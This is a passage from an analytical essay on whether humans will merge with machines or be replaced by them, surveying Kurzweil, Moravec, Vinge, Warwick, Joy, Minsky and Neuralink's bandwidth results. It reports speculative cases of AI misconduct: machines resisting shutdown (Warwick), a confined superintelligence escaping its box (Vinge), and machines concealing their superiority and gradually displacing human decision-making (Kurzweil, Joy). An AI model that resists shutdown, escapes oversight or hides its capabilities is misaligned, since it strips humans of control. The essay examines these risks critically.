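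Even if the law is correct, it implies only that computers will overtake their inventors, not that the inventors will join them. Kurzweil's own first chapter gives a reason to doubt that they will. Several human subspecies once made tools, and only the cleverest and most aggressive survived. He concluded that the more technologically advanced group ends up dominant, and added that this "may not bode well" once machines surpass people. The passage resembles Moravec's story of the marsupials. Kurzweil still had to explain why people would move their minds into machines, and he pointed to the choices of ordinary customers.

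### One implant at a time

Jack, the customer in Kurzweil's example, lives sometime in the twenty-first century and is losing his hearing. He gets a cochlear implant and likes it. The device contains extra circuits for recognising speech, so he pays to switch them on, and they bypass the ageing part of his brain that used to do this. Next he buys an implant that sharpens his vision. His memory is fading, so he has it treated too, and old events become vivid again, including some he would have preferred to forget. His friends notice that he is sharper, but he has the same sense of humour and the same silly grin. Eventually he can have his whole brain scanned and replaced with faster, more reliable circuits, and keep a backup in case of accidents.

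Kurzweil admitted that this last step was "perhaps more frightening than appealing", and he questioned whether the person who results would still be Jack. But he thought the benefits would eventually be too great for people to refuse. Jack's story is his best argument for merger. Nobody forces Jack to do anything, and every purchase gives him something he wants. Moravec's customers also buy one thing at a time, but they end up owning remarkable robots while remaining as they were. Jack's purchases improve Jack himself, so he gains the power that the technology creates.

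The choice to merge becomes less free as the century goes on. In 2019, Molly's children have to eat a paste containing millions of tiny computers that settle in their cells and report the children's location. Only adults can block the signal, and Molly supposes that everyone will carry the devices eventually. In 2029, she needs implants to keep up with her work. By 2099, she says, anyone doing serious work has to be on "the other side", her phrase for life as software. Refusing an implant means giving up a convenience in 2019 but most of what society has to offer in 2099, because so many others have accepted by then. Each person may still be better off accepting, but that does not show that people would have chosen the final result at the start.

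Kurzweil was also optimistic because he thought people would not face an alien rival. Engineers would copy the human brain, so people would sympathise with machine minds more easily than they do with animals. In Molly's family, for example, George helps her son with his homework, and she thinks he is wiser and gentler than anyone on the census commission. But Kurzweil also wrote in his prologue that the machines' values and emotions would not necessarily be the same as people's. His timetable raises another difficulty. In 2029, when machines pass the Turing test, scientists have worked out fewer than half of the brain's specialised regions. They do not finish until some time before 2099. The first machines to equal people would therefore be only partly human in design, and they would be running much of the world before anyone could fully copy a brain.

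### What could go wrong

Kurzweil thought that only the destruction of the whole evolutionary process could prevent merger, and his epilogue lists several ways in which a species might bring that about:

- A nuclear war could ruin the environment that the species and its technology both depend on.
- Nanobots that copy themselves could fail to stop, through sabotage or a software error, and consume living and non-living matter alike. He supposed that some planets must already be covered in them.
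- Larger robots that can reproduce could harm their makers, because of malicious design or a programming mistake.
- Someone could release an engineered virus before the species had moved its intelligence out of its vulnerable bodies.
- Software viruses could attack minds that had already moved.

Molly's history includes milder versions of some of these dangers. In 2013 a former student in Oklahoma releases a modified flu virus that kills 16,000 people, partly because the agency in charge contaminates its first batches of the antidote. By 2099 the search for software viruses reportedly uses more than half of the Web's computing power, and 90 percent of the Web's capacity once vanished and nobody has adequately explained why. People who have merged with machines are therefore safe from flu but vulnerable to attacks on the network they run on.

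Implants would create a similar weakness much earlier. In his December 1999 article, Kurzweil warned that a government, an extremist group or a clever individual could put trillions of undetectable nanobots into food or water and use them to monitor or even control people's thoughts. He proposed patrol nanobots that would hunt down the intruders, much like antivirus software.

The harmful robots are the danger in the epilogue closest to Moravec's ending, but Kurzweil attributed them to malice or error. He did not list the possibility that worried Moravec, in which machines work as intended and outcompete people until people can no longer afford to live.

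Kurzweil gave the civilisation on a planet in the Earth's position a "better than even chance" of not destroying itself, and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. He did not explain how he reached the figure. It allows for a risk of almost one in two, so when he called merger inevitable he can only have meant inevitable for a species that survives. At the end of the chapter on 1999, his questioner asks whether "we risk the survival of the human race" for what Kurzweil has just called a spiritual quest to expand the mind. "Yeah, basically," he answers. He believed that the likely gains were worth the risk, but admitted that he could not easily demonstrate this.

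### Who the humans of 2099 are

The blurred line between humans and computers in Kurzweil's 2099 obscures its inhabitants' very different histories. Some, like Molly, lived for decades with a biological brain before moving to computers. Others still think with neurons and use implants to extend them. A third group consists of machine intelligences built from general models of the human brain, with many improvements. They claim to be human, although they are not based on any particular person. The book's example is George, who started out as an assistant program.

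Kurzweil forecast that "software-based humans" would vastly outnumber people who still use neurons. The phrase covers both Molly and George, and he did not say how many there would be of each. If most are like Molly, humanity has moved from neurons to software and "merger" is the right word, but if most are like George, most of the population is machines that people built separately and that call themselves human, which looks much more like replacement.

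The dialogues give some support to both readings. Molly says that nearly everyone has crossed to the other side, so most people who could move have done so. But only a limited number of people were ever born, while George in 2029 could already have invented thousands of personalities and submitted them to the census. Uploaded people might also copy themselves, so we can't work out the balance between uploaded and invented minds from the book. Minds with no human past would probably be easier to multiply.

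Molly's commission faced this problem in 2029 and did not solve it. It declined to count programs that merely imitated a particular person, and it seemed politically necessary that anyone counted have at least some original neurons. Some machines got counted anyway by passing for human. By 2099 the authorities count computing power instead of people, because minds combine and divide too freely.

Molly shows why individuals have become hard to classify. She and George can separate their personalities, but they share all their knowledge all the time. When Kurzweil jokes about a female spider devouring a small male, she answers that George is the big spider, and she accepts a comparison of George's mind to a large solar system. Molly, who was once human, is much the smaller partner, even in the book's model of a happy merger.

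It is also uncertain whether all these beings have experiences. The book's timeline calls the beings of 2099 "conscious entities". When Kurzweil reissued the forecast in 2000, he changed this to "apparently conscious entities" and added that some philosophers in 2029 would still deny that machines could be conscious. The correction affects the three groups differently. A person with implants is as conscious as anyone, at least while most of the brain remains, but we have to take it on trust that George has experiences.

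*Unmodified humans*, who decline both implants and uploading, survive in this future but have no part in running it. Kurzweil wrote that they cannot take part in meaningful conversation with people who have implants. Molly calls them MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans", and says that they are no longer easy to find. Artists still compose music that an unmodified person could follow, but they do it for the challenge of working within the limits, as a modern composer might write for old instruments. Molly says that she respects one group that rejects enhancement on principle, though she is sure that one of its leaders, whom she recently heard speak, has at least one implant.

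The law protects unmodified humans. Molly calls it the "grandfather legislation" and describes it as a way of honouring where her kind came from. She says that she and others like her have "a lot of respect" for unmodified humans, and that the law requires it. Unmodified humans are in a position similar to that of Moravec's pensioners, but weaker in one way. The pensioners can at least try to defend their income, because they have votes and the robots do not. In Kurzweil's 2099, machine-based intelligences have secured their basic rights, and the small minority of unmodified humans depends on the continuing respect of everyone else.

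### Machines first, enhancement later

In Kurzweil's timetable, machines catch up with people before implants that improve thinking are widespread, although the word "merger" suggests that the two advance together. Supercomputers match the brain's hardware capacity by 2009, and affordable computers do so by 2019. Implants for memory and reasoning begin to appear around 2029, when computers already hold more than 99 percent of the combined computing capacity of people and machines. Raw power is not intelligence, so 2029, when machines pass the Turing test, is a fairer date for when they catch up. Using that date shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because most people in 2029 use devices that improve their senses, while devices that improve thinking are still new. Even Molly, who likes to be among the first to try things, learns far more slowly than George.

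The book gives no date for when most people become machines. Its time line has synthetic food becoming common in 2049, and Molly recalls that manufactured organs replaced people's bodies a couple of decades later, which suggests about 2070. For some forty years, people who are still largely biological would live among machines that surpass them in most respects and keep improving. If all 12 billion people of 2029 were still thinking with unaided neurons in 2099, their brains together would account for roughly one part in 40 billion billion billion of the world's computing.

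During those decades people would depend on the machines' good behaviour. Kurzweil wrote that machines do not seem threatening in 2029 because their designers made them obedient, and that people know they can no longer do without them. That obedience is already weakening. Machine magistrates officially act on behalf of a human judge but make most of the decisions themselves, and machines review important human decisions before carrying them out. They also avoid drawing attention to their superiority, "for reasons of political sensitivity". Moravec described how built-in laws and police clauses might keep robot companies loyal, though he called the arrangement unstable. Kurzweil's future also requires machines more capable than people to keep treating them well, but he offered no comparable plan for the years before most people could merge.

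## Merging to avoid being replaced, and whether people could keep pace

Other writers saw any delay between the arrival of capable machines and widespread merger as a reason to hurry. They argued that if machines are going to outgrow people, people should join in the growth so that whatever ends up running the world is still partly human. Merger can prevent replacement only if people merge before separately built machines take over, and if a merged person can then keep up with a machine that has no biological part to slow it down.

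### Vinge's case for amplifying people

In 1993 Vinge turned to intelligence amplification after rejecting two ways of controlling a superhuman machine. The first, proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, was to confine such machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge compared a confined machine to a person locked at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind, as Moravec later proposed for his robot companies. Vinge thought rules strict enough to work would leave a machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs.

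Amplification would at least let people take part in what was coming, and Vinge thought it would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and extending a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one. Amplification was also already under way, because every improvement in how people find and share information adds a little to their natural intelligence, though most of the developers did not see their work that way. Vinge guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

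Vinge also offered a precedent, which he admitted was conjectural. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an attachment to a more primitive kind of life that grew as crystals. The example is less comforting than Vinge made it sound, because if Cairns-Smith was right, the attachment outgrew its host, and nobody finds living crystals today.

Most of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. He wanted decision-support software that took as much guidance from its users as it gave them information, and chess tournaments that admitted teams of a person and a computer. He also discussed direct links to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits a second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but engineers would first have to understand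 the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast connection to the ones a brain already has would be far harder still, so Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could form around the electrodes.

Chess later provided a small test of whether a person adds anything to a strong machine. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played a match in which both sides could consult computers. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For a while, Vinge was right that a team could beat either partner alone, but the advantage lasted only while the two partners were good at different things. The programs kept improving while the people did not, and today a human partner can seldom improve on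 a top program's choice of move. Human judgement may stay useful for longer in other fields, because chess is a narrow game with a clear winner.

Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building artificial intelligence, but he could not. He thought amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, he argued, so a being designed from scratch might well be kinder. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, remember where they came from, and treat unmodified people well, perhaps even letting them appear to be masters of "godlike slaves". Moravec had the same worry about amplified people and proposed making them leave the planet.

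Even if merging works perfectly as a defence against being replaced, it protects only the people who merge. The rest would still live beside beings far more capable than themselves. Having human ancestors would not make those beings safe, since human conquerors have harmed the people they ruled.

### Absorbing the machines

The philosopher Max More was more confident. He belonged to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose members wanted to use technology to go beyond human limits. His *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, May 2000) replied to Bill Joy's proposal that humanity should give up its most dangerous lines of research. More argued that six billion people would never agree to this. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He also thought a partial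 ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and others would not.

More also thought that Joy feared the wrong forecast. Joy had cited only Moravec on runaway artificial intelligence, and More described Moravec's future as an "apartheid of human and machine". More considered Kurzweil's quite different scenario more plausible, and found it odd that Joy had read Kurzweil's book but never discussed that scenario. In it, people gradually add computer technology to themselves, and biology and technology become one system instead of two populations.

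More drew his practical advice from business. Dominant companies used to try to suppress inventions that threatened them, whereas Cisco and Microsoft adopted such inventions and built on them. More wanted humanity to treat nonbiological intelligence the same way, by building it into organisations and connecting it directly to human bodies. He wrote that there would be no conflict between us and them because "They become part of us." He argued that the faster and more continuously people absorbed each advance, the smaller the risk that technology would outpace them.

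Merging in small, steady steps makes a sudden gap between people and machines less likely, and people would not be at war with machines they had absorbed. But others could still build separate machines. More himself said that less cautious or less benevolent developers would ignore even mild voluntary limits, and he called for defences against "rogue AIs". The merged people would have to be strong enough to resist those machines. The business comparison is also weak, because a company that adopts a rival's invention usually stays in charge by being much larger than what it takes in, whereas the machine part of a merged person would soon be larger than the human part.

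More answered Vinge's worry about human aggression by proposing that people use the new technologies to "debug human nature." They would study the neural basis of emotion and motivation, then refine their own. If that worked, amplified people need not be sinister. But they would have to make these changes before they became powerful, and someone who wants power has little reason to remove that desire first.

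### Warwick's implants

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the same case for merging and had devices implanted in his own body. His 1997 book *March of the Machines* argued that a takeover by intelligent machines was all but inevitable. Businesses would keep automating because it was profitable, and arms races would push armies to give their robots more independence. Machines that could modify themselves might develop a will to survive, and would then resist being switched off. Warwick expected humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, asked why Warwick continued his cybernetics research if he believed this.

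In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (October 1999), Warwick said he was trying to increase human brainpower "with a view to maybe save the world". He expected computers to match the human brain within 20 to 30 years. They were already better at speed, memory and logic, and they could sense ultraviolet light and X-rays, which people could never do without implants. He thought something would eventually surpass humans, because that was how evolution worked. He thought only connecting machine intelligence to the human brain in some way was likely to help, and he called this "a race against time".

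Warwick received his first implant in August 1998. The small glass capsule under the skin of his arm sent out a radio signal that identified him. As he walked through his department, doors opened, lights came on and a voice box greeted him, though an identity card in his pocket could have opened the same doors. In *Cyborg 1.0*, Warwick wrote that the aim was to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant. He kept the capsule for only nine days because, he told Salon, he worried that it might explode or move around his body.

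Warwick's second implant was more serious. On 14 March 2002 (the date reported by DW), surgeons in Oxford fired an array of 100 tiny pins into the main nerve of his left arm. In *Don's Diary* (Times Higher Education, 2002), Warwick describes a two-hour operation that he did not need and that could have permanently damaged his hand. Wires from the array connected his nervous system to a computer. According to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, when he closed his hand at Columbia University in New York, a robotic hand 3,400 miles away in Reading closed too. He also controlled an electric wheelchair. His wife Irena had agreed to a similar implant, and each time she moved her hand, his nerve received a pulse.

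Signals therefore passed in both directions between a healthy person's nerves and a machine. But both devices were in his arm, and neither improved his memory or reasoning, so they could not have helped him compete with the machines he had written about.

Warwick hoped to have a sensor in his brain by 2015. Scientific American pointed out that he might not find a doctor willing to implant one without a medical reason. Brain surgery on a healthy person puts them at risk for no medical benefit, so surgeons and regulators have good reason to refuse it. Merging with machines therefore has to advance through patients, one approved treatment at a time, while people building computers face no comparable delay.

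Warwick's remarks raise doubts about what merging as a defence would preserve. After a few days with the capsule he felt strangely close to the computer, and he told Salon that anyone who links their brain to a machine becomes something different, with different values and judgement. After merging, he might survive and prosper but no longer care about what he had set out to save. His concern for it had already weakened somewhat when he predicted that people who refused implants would be a "subspecies", kept as humans now keep cows.

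### How much of a merged person would be human

If people do merge with machines in time, we can use Kurzweil's figures to calculate how much of the resulting mind would be biological. In 1999 he estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every twelve months. If someone's implant starts out doing as much computing as their brain, and they spend the same amount every year to keep it up to date, the machine part doubles each year while the brain stays the same. After *t* years, the biological share of the person's total computing power is 1/(1 + 2ᵗ).

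| Years after the two parts are equal | Machine part (brain = 1) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Different assumptions change the dates but not the pattern. An implant that starts with a thousandth of the brain's power takes about ten years to match it, after which the table applies. At Moravec's slower rate of one doubling every two years, the biological share falls to 0.1 percent after twenty years instead of ten.

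After ten years, a purely artificial rival with the same machine hardware and no brain has 1,024 units of computing power, and this merged person has 1,025. So an enhanced person can keep up in raw capacity. But almost all of that capacity is machine, and the brain, which adds about a thousandth, comes with a body that needs food, sleep and medical care. If competition were hard enough, a merged person would gain by dropping the brain and spending the money for the body's upkeep on hardware. The comparison also assumes equal budgets, and a large company could buy far more hardware than any individual.

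People who favour merger reply that the person grows as a whole. Kurzweil counted nonbiological thinking as human, and on that view the additions are as much a part of the person as the original brain. Similarly, adults learned most of what they know after the age of five, but they do not regard that knowledge as foreign to them. Vinge described a mind that had grown for a very long time as "everything the original was, but vastly more".

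I would not use the table to decide who somebody is, and a small part can direct a much larger one. But Vinge wrote those words just after asking what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the one it started from. He concluded that even a single person who grew this way would be new life growing gradually out of the old.

The comparison with growing up also depends on how closely the implant and the brain are connected. An adult's later knowledge grew in the same brain as the earlier knowledge, through that person's own experience, whereas an implant might come from the factory already trained. Whether the implant extends its owner's mind or merely works alongside it depends on how much information can pass between the two.

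### The speed of the connection

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 because he thought the connection between people and computers was too slow. He described the company's long-term purpose as a fast link to the brain "such that we can be symbiotic with AI", and complained that people cannot communicate quickly enough through their fingers. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the California Institute of Technology neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) called this belief "the Musk illusion" and argued that fingers are not what limits how fast people communicate.

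Zheng and Meister start with a skilled typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. To see whether the hands set this limit, they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded after studying it. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits in that time, or roughly 12 bits a second, with hardly any movement. A champion at memorising packs of cards reached about 18 bits a second. The senses collect something like a billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so little of this reaches thought and action. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already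 handle.

Results from implants so far fit the prediction. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that the best of three patients in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second in 2017, and that Musk expected Neuralink to beat existing records "by orders of magnitude". Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an article on a site for Musk enthusiasts, put able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits a second and reported that several Neuralink participants had exceeded that range, one of them in his first week. Matching able-bodied users is a remarkable achievement for people who cannot move their hands.

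The device itself carries far more data than that. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) puts the radio link of Neuralink's implant at about a million bits a second and the raw signal from its electrodes at about 200 million. The implant therefore transmits some 100,000 times more information than its user expresses through it. A better radio or more electrodes would help software work out what the user wants, but the user would not form intentions any faster.

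Another implant company, Paradromics, disputes that the brain sets such a low limit. In *Think Fast*, it claimed more than 200 bits a second for its own device on a test it had designed. Jiang (2026) explained in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why such a figure may not carry over to people's thinking. A device can pick up a word that someone considered and rejected, or a movement they prepared and cancelled. These signals count as communication only once the person has chosen and confirmed them, which takes time however good the recording is. Jiang also acknowledged that all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans remains possible. The 10-bit figure is solid evidence about what people do now, but it is less reliable as a guide to what a well-connected brain could do.

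Even a much faster connection might not make anyone cleverer. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya compared humans with bonobos, whose eyes, ears and hands carry about as much information as ours. The difference lies in how the brain is built, so "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." mdserruya concluded that real enhancement would require an additional brain-like structure that develops alongside the original. Vinge's embryo experiments suggested something similar. If this is right, the people best able to merge would be those who grew up with the technology, and adults who hoped to escape replacement would be too late.

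Musk has also made the more modest argument that people need to steer machines rather than match them. Muskwiki's *human ai symbiosis*, an anonymous collection of his statements, quotes him as saying that a much higher human output rate would help to "align collective human will with AI". The argument has some merit, since it is hard to serve people who can barely express what they want. But a slow channel is enough for the most important instructions, such as "stop", which needs only one bit, and a faster link would not make the machine obey them.

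A merged mind must therefore either wait for its biological part before acting, and lose to rivals that do not wait, or act first and let the biological part find out afterwards what it has done. Zheng and Meister mentioned tournaments of the computer game StarCraft that admit artificial players only if they slow down to a human rate of action. They expected that once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that think at thousands of bits a second. They compared people on such roads to snails on a motorway, and thought people should keep off.

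Some decisions are slower than that. People take months to decide whom to marry or whether to go to war, and a slow brain could make decisions like these for a fast machine. This arrangement would be fairly secure in a society whose laws limited competition, as the StarCraft rules do. But laws strong enough to restrain purely artificial minds would also protect people who had never merged.

### The forecasts in late 2026

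Kurzweil predicted that machines would routinely pass the Turing test by 2029, and that implants for memory and reasoning would become available at about the same time. With three years to go, AI is on or ahead of schedule. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a computer program at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like a human, the judges took it for the real person 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil had a harder test in mind, but AI systems now also write large programs with little supervision and prove new mathematical theorems.

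The implants are far behind. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a *pivotal trial*, the late-stage study a company relies on when it seeks permission to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company counted more than 30 participants in its work so far. The trial is meant for people with paralysis, and patients with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the ability to move, may be eligible. Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or when the trial would end, and the implant remains experimental.

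Vance, in *The Merge*, described the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes detect his intention to move, and he can now direct a cursor, play chess and send messages by thought. The implant works like a computer mouse, giving him the same access to AI systems that other people have through their hands, although Vance wrote of him having AI "fused right into his brain".

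Typing by implant shows a similar gap. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* described a participant who typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 percent of the words. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is a little under 2 bits a second, less than a fifth of their skilled typist's rate. Vinge thought 100 bits a second, which he regarded as a low rate, would help stroke patients. Even the fastest Neuralink users reach only about a tenth of that.

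These devices do what their makers designed them for, but the Neuralink trial does not test anything that would improve a healthy mind. So far AI has come before implants that could do that, as Kurzweil's timetable implied, and the gap looks wider than he expected. A developer can release a better AI model to every user on the same day, while each new implant needs an operation.

Advanced AI might close the gap by speeding up neuroscience, and supporters of merger can reasonably hope for this. But if people need superhuman machines to design the technology that makes them superhuman, they will first have to get safely through a period in which the machines are ahead. Merger could not protect them from the danger of that period, because it would only come afterward.

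### The argument's later supporters

Kurzweil still expects people to merge with machines. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, keeps 2029 as the date for human-level machine intelligence and predicts that nanobots will connect brains to computers on the internet during the 2030s. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that wants people to inhale tiny charged particles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read and stimulate the brain without surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as saying "Ultimately we want to merge" the smartphone with the brain. The company was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed to visitors was a non-working mock-up.

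Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the defensive argument most starkly in his 2017 essay "The Merge". He wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out what a successful merger would look like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman later co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* discussed his essay and argued that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines much faster.

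Musk now talks in public mainly about patients. In October 2026 he described one Neuralink implant for paralysis and another for blindness, and hoped that later versions would help people walk and use their hands again (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis*). This need not mean he has changed his mind, because a company seeking approval for a medical device has good reason to talk about medicine. According to Vance, Musk thinks Arbaugh is a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one.

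Some younger researchers want to merge without surgery. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that trains AI models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the head into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicted that AI would stop being a coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with" and become a joyful extension of its user. As an example, she imagined a morning in 2027 when she wears a band around her head to review the work of an AI agent that has been doing research without her for more than a day. Every ten seconds, the band sends the agent her half-formed reactions as instructions. She first asks for clearer labels on a graph and a better opening paragraph.

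## The views that both endings were the same, or that neither would come

Merging can protect people from being replaced only if the two outcomes are different. Several writers of the period thought they were the same, and some welcomed that outcome while others dreaded it. A smaller group expected neither merging nor replacement.

### One ending, welcomed

Moravec sometimes treated the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of taste. In the abstract of "The Age of Robots", he left it to the reader's "point of view" whether humanity would have produced a successor or transformed itself. He repeated the sentence word for word a year later in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

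The abstract describes only machines that engineers build generation by generation. Nobody in it has an implant or moves into a computer, so the "humanity" that transforms itself can't be the people alive at the time. It has to be something like the stock of human abilities and knowledge. The paper supports this reading, since Moravec wrote that robotics was gradually transferring people's powers of perception and movement into machinery, and he called the pensioners the "original-model human race", as if robots were the next model. If humanity is a stock of abilities, moving it to better hardware does transform humanity, whether or not any particular person goes along. But separately built machines take over whether we call this transformation or replacement, and a pensioner on Earth does not turn into anything in either case.

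He had better grounds for the claim about people who do convert, because he expected former humans and former companies in space to trade designs until their origins hardly mattered. This reasoning applies only to people who leave for space, and only after they have changed a great deal.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found artificial intelligence research and taught at MIT, reached a similar view by way of medicine. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with ageing. The average human lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115, because natural selection does little for people who have finished raising their children. Doctors would therefore have to replace organs as they wore out. Minsky reasoned that hearts are only pumps and muscles are motors, but that the brain is harder to replace because a transplant would remove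 the knowledge that makes the patient a particular person. Surgeons might instead replace worn-out parts of the brain one at a time. The brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so the remaining parts could help retrain the new one.

Minsky also wanted to improve the brain, which he thought was close to its limits. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people never retained more than about two bits a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky suggested attaching new abilities through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. He expected that engineers would eventually find a way to replace every part, and that people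 would then have made themselves into machines.

Up to this point Minsky had been describing merger. He then asked whether machines would replace us, and answered that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's idea of mind children, and much of the rest of the essay is about new beings. They might think a million times faster than people, so half a minute would seem like a year to them. Someone would have to decide how many of them to make and what they should know from the start. He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

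A patient who has brain parts replaced hopes to survive the change, whereas a child is a different person. Minsky used his theory of the mind to move from the first case to the second. He dismissed the idea that people contain a special spark that machines must lack. He thought the brain runs many different processes, so that when one gets stuck another can take over, and that engineers could build such a system in a computer. If he was right, a machine can have a mind as fully as a person can, but it doesn't follow that the machine's mind is the same one that some person used to have.

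The best support for Minsky's position is a possibility he mentioned in passing, that a future system might examine two people's minds and compile a new one from both. The result would remember two lives without clearly being either person, and if many such beings existed, it would be hard to tell survivors from descendants. But this was one option among many, and Minsky's informal polls suggest that few people would have wanted any of them. At least three quarters of his audiences felt that human lives were already too long. If they acted on that feeling, they would have robot descendants but would not replace their own brains.

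### One ending, feared

Joy treated the two endings as the same because he thought people would be lost in both. His alarm began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle. As Joy remembered it, Kurzweil said that people "were going to become robots or fuse with robots or something like that". Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, and the passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from someone else.

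The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In one, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Nobody deliberately hands over power, and the machines do not seize it. In the other case, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children until they die out, or look after them so thoroughly that they live like domestic animals. Readers learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. He then read Moravec's *Robot* and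 found support for that reasoning in its story of the marsupials.

Joy then described two "dreams of robotics". In the first, intelligent machines do all the work and people live in leisure. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough to build an intelligent robot. After that, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes copies of itself, and Moravec thought people might not survive meeting one. In the second dream, people gradually replace themselves with their own technology and become nearly immortal by downloading their minds. The computer designer Danny Hillis had told Joy that people would get used to this, but Joy did not think any people would be left to do so. He asked what the chances were that anyone would still be themselves after a download, "or even human". He thought that life as a robot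 would probably have nothing recognisably human about it, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

Joy gave reasons for his fears about the first dream. Kaczynski's account of growing dependence on machines explains why each step would seem sensible to the people taking it, and Kurzweil's own forecast for 2029, in which machine magistrates make most of the decisions, describes much of the same process. Joy also doubted that anyone would get a robot species right, because he had spent decades trying to make software reliable without fully succeeding.

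The claim about the second dream has no such support, because nobody in Kaczynski's passage merges with anything. Joy did not say what a person would lose in a download, or at which stage. He also ignored the arguments for pattern identity, including the example of the robot surgeon, which Moravec used to argue that the patient survives. Joy's remark about children is an answer to Moravec, since people who expect to live on as uploads do not think of the upload as their child.

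Whether both dreams end with the human race gone depends on this unargued claim. If downloaded people are still people, the second dream offers a way to survive the first, which is roughly how More read Kurzweil when he replied to Joy. Joy came closest to offering a reason at the end of his essay, where he wrote that people find the essence of their humanity in caring for particular things and other people. One could try to argue from this that a mind with no body and no prospect of death would stop caring in the same way. Joy did not make that argument, and it would be hard to make, since people who lose the use of their bodies go on loving their families.

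His case for giving up some lines of research can stand whether or not uploads count as human. He worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots can all copy themselves, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause destruction that once required a government. A plague that killed everyone, for example, would be a catastrophe in either case.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also treated the two forecasts as one. In an essay on the books of 1999, he grouped Kurzweil's with Moravec's and with *The Spike* by the technology writer Damien Broderick. He said all three claimed that humanity was about to produce its own successors and so make itself obsolete. This describes Moravec's forecast well, but Kurzweil had insisted that the machines of 2099 would be human in origin and that most people would have joined them. Hofstadter thought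 the books needed attention mainly because their authors had excellent credentials and serious publications had reviewed the books, often favourably. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec together in the *New York Times*, was sceptical about their views of consciousness but accepted their extraordinary technical claims.

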